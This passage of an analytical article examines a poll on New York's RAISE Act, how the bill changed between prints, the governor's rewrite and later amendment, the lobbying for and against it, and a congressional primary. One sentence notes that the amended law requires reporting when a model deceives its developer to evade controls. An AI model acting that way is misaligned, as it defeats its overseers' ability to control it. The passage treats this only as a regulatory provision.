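The answers still suggest that few voters would turn against a legislator for supporting the bill, since only 4% said it would count against a candidate. That is weaker than Shelter's claim that supporting the bill "pays political dividends". To test his claim, a pollster could describe the same two candidates to all respondents, tell a random half that one candidate supports the RAISE Act, and compare how the two halves would vote.

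## The bill respondents heard about and the law that was signed

The RAISE Act changed several times after Beacon's interviews in May 2025, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Voters who supported the bill as Beacon described it did not necessarily support the later versions.

Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. When New York legislators amend a bill, they issue a new "print", a full replacement text with a letter added to the bill number. Open States' *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) dates the Assembly's print A to 16 May, the second day of Beacon's interviews. The Senate kept its original print until 3 June, according to *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* from the bill tracker PRIA. Both houses moved to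 print B on 9 June, the day Shelter published the poll, and passed it on 12 June.

### The versions before passage

The original version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and protected employees who reported dangers. The maximum fine was 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for repeat violations.

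Print A replaced those percentages with flat limits of $10 million and $30 million, as the New York State Senate's text of 3 June shows. The Assembly's print A probably made the same change. The flat limits lowered the maximum for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the limit for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. Print B then removed the audits and the employee protections.

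Every printed Senate version of the bill banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that acted with little or no human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

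Shelter mentioned none of the provisions that changed between prints, so his description fits each print about equally well. He described the dangers more loosely than the bill defines them. He gave disruption of the power grid as an example, but under the bill a blackout would count only if it caused harm on that scale in one of those two ways. The bill's definition would probably not cover an attack on the grid in which a person directed an AI system step by step.

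The Senate passed the bill 58–1, with Republicans voting 21–0 in favor. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post that goes through the bill, gives the Assembly vote as 119–22, with Democrats voting 95–0 and Republicans 24–22. Assembly Republicans were almost evenly split, although 82% of Republican voters supported the bill, according to Shelter.

### Hochul's rewrite

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December. That week she proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, a California law from September 2025 that relies mainly on transparency. Lapowsky reported the proposal in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two sources who had seen it.

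Hochul used a chapter amendment, a common procedure in Albany in which a governor agrees to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass agreed changes afterwards. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reports that Hochul had wanted to give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, as California does, but accepted 72 hours in negotiations with legislators. Legislators also won a new state office to oversee the law, but they lost the ban on releasing unsafe models.

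Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) suggest another motive: the California model seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

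The agreed changes became a separate bill, S8828. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and that Hochul signed it on 27 March. The bill repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

S8828 also moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The version Hochul signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March, so the stricter text was nominally in force for about a week before the amendment replaced it.

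### Three texts compared

The table compares Shelter's description with print B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed, and with the New York State Assembly's text of the 2026 amendment.

| Provision | Shelter's description | Bill as passed | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests for catastrophic risks before release | A written protocol with detailed tests; developer keeps the results | Developer follows its own published framework and summarizes its risk assessments |
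| Safeguards | "Reasonable safeguards" if tests find serious threats | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | The measures in the developer's own framework |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No mention | Yes | No |
| Developers covered | Those with "the most advanced AI systems" | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
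| Maximum fines | No amount | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | No mention | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |

The amendment kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed what developers must report. The bill as passed required them to report the theft of a model if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. In June, Gounardes's office gave theft by a "malicious actor" as an example of what companies would have to disclose (New York State Senate). Under the amended law, developers must report a theft only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The law requires a report before anyone is harmed in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

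The change from computing costs to revenue means that a start-up could spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model but earn too little to face the main duties. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the amendment's fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

The amended law could cover some high-revenue companies' models that the original bill would have missed. It defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used in training, 10^26, and drops the $100 million minimum cost. As computing gets cheaper, a company could reach that threshold for less than $100 million.

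The bill as passed also covered some smaller models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation. Lapowsky writes that legislators wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. But to be covered, a developer would have needed to spend more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the bill might not have covered DeepSeek. The amendment dropped the distillation provision.

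The amended law is stricter in a few respects. It counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, compared with 100 in the bill. Large developers must register with the new office, pay for its work and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) could therefore call the amendment an expansion, even though it removed the bill's strongest provision.

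### How much of the support carries over

The amended law kept the ideas that the largest developers should assess catastrophic risks and that the Attorney General should be able to penalize them, so the reported support applies best to those. It applies less well to safeguards. If a company's tests found a serious threat, the bill as passed would have required the company to add adequate safeguards or hold the model back. Under the amended law, the company could release the model as long as it followed its own framework and reported its findings honestly. Anyone who supported the bill because it required safeguards might find the final law too weak, though they might still prefer it to no law.

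Shelter's description doesn't include the 72-hour rule, the revenue test, the size of the fines or the new office, so the 84% doesn't measure support for them. In California, a new state office was much less popular than safety requirements when the AI Policy Institute asked about each separately.

Shelter also didn't mention the ban on releasing dangerous models. Hochul removed that provision, and the poll can't show that voters wanted it unless Beacon's unpublished question included it.

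### How campaigners used the figure

After the bill passed, supporters used the poll to press Hochul to sign. The letter in Care2's petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* stated that "84% of New Yorkers support the bill's goals", without naming a pollster. Another online form carried the same letter. The petition also repeated Shelter's description of the bill almost word for word.

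Shelter had claimed support for the bill itself. Support for the bill's goals is a looser claim. It is easier to defend when the poll question is unknown, but less informative about the legislation, because people can share a bill's goals but reject its methods. Even the trade groups that opposed the RAISE Act wrote that they shared "the goal of ensuring the safe and equitable distribution" of AI.

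The petition's letter to Hochul said that the bill "simply requires" the largest developers to publish and follow safety protocols and to report major incidents. This description omits the ban and fits the amended law better than the bill supporters were asking her to sign. On 12 December a group of parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul more specifically to sign the bill "as passed" (Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025)).

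No known statement by Hochul or a legislator cites the poll. Gounardes did not mention it when the Senate passed the bill, and he and Bores did not mention it when they announced the signing (New York State Senate). It does not appear in the published quotations from Hochul's approval message either. The poll came out three days before the vote, but the timing alone is not evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

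### The opponents' case and the lobbying

In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a group including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would slow innovation and burden young companies. The group was responding to the original print, since it objected to annual audits and to fines based on computing costs, both of which legislators removed before the vote. It also warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model, but no Senate print of the bill required this.

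Their objection about liability has more substance. They argued that a developer can't foresee every way other people might misuse a general-purpose model. Print B partly addressed this by holding a developer responsible for another person's actions only if the developer had contributed substantially to the harm and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it.

The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers of open-source AI, still objected. On 10 June it told legislative leaders that these tests were too uncertain, particularly for open-source models. Once such a model is public, its developer has little control over how people use it. The alliance predicted that companies would stop releasing large open-source models in New York, leaving start-ups to pay for alternatives. It also called computing power a poor measure of danger, since smaller models were already competing with the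 largest ones.

The bill's high threshold for harm weakens this case, because most misuse of an open model would fall far short of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the developer of a very capable open model would still have had to judge whether releasing it was reasonable, with no way to recall it afterwards. Removing the ban reduced the legal risk of that judgment.

Shelter's article does not indicate that Beacon presented any of these arguments to respondents. When the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball included the open-source argument in their California question, 62% still supported SB 1047.

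NetChoice later urged Hochul to veto the bill, arguing in part that it raised First Amendment concerns by compelling companies to speak. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. Gounardes and Bores said opponents had spent "millions" against their bill but gave no breakdown.

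In the week of Hochul's proposal, a super PAC called Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores, who was by then running for Congress. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give any to candidates. Leading the Future's funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said in its advertisements that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

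Supporters had money and access too. Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and supporters organized calls to her office. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions. Neither statement shows why Hochul wanted the rewrite, though the result was close to what many companies had asked for.

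### Bores's race for Congress

Bores's campaign looked like a chance to test Shelter's claim that voters would reward supporters of the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026, and lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

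The result is weak evidence of how voters viewed the RAISE Act. Lasher also supported it, so a voter who cared only about the act had no strong reason to prefer either man. Lasher is the first co-sponsor listed in the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*, and after winning he promised not to take his cues from AI companies.

Money also came from both sides of the AI industry. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, while groups favoring AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. Lasher had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

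Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash raised his support. The advertising in his favor could also explain the rise.

Voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates. Lasher was the retiring congressman's preferred successor. Bores had to explain his past work for the technology company Palantir, which he said he left over its work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). AI may not have mattered much to most voters. Rogelberg cites a national survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, even though its importance had risen more than that of any other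 issue.

This was also a Democratic primary in one heavily Democratic district, whereas Beacon had polled registered voters of all parties statewide. Few state legislative races would be a better test, because only 23 members of the two houses voted against the bill.
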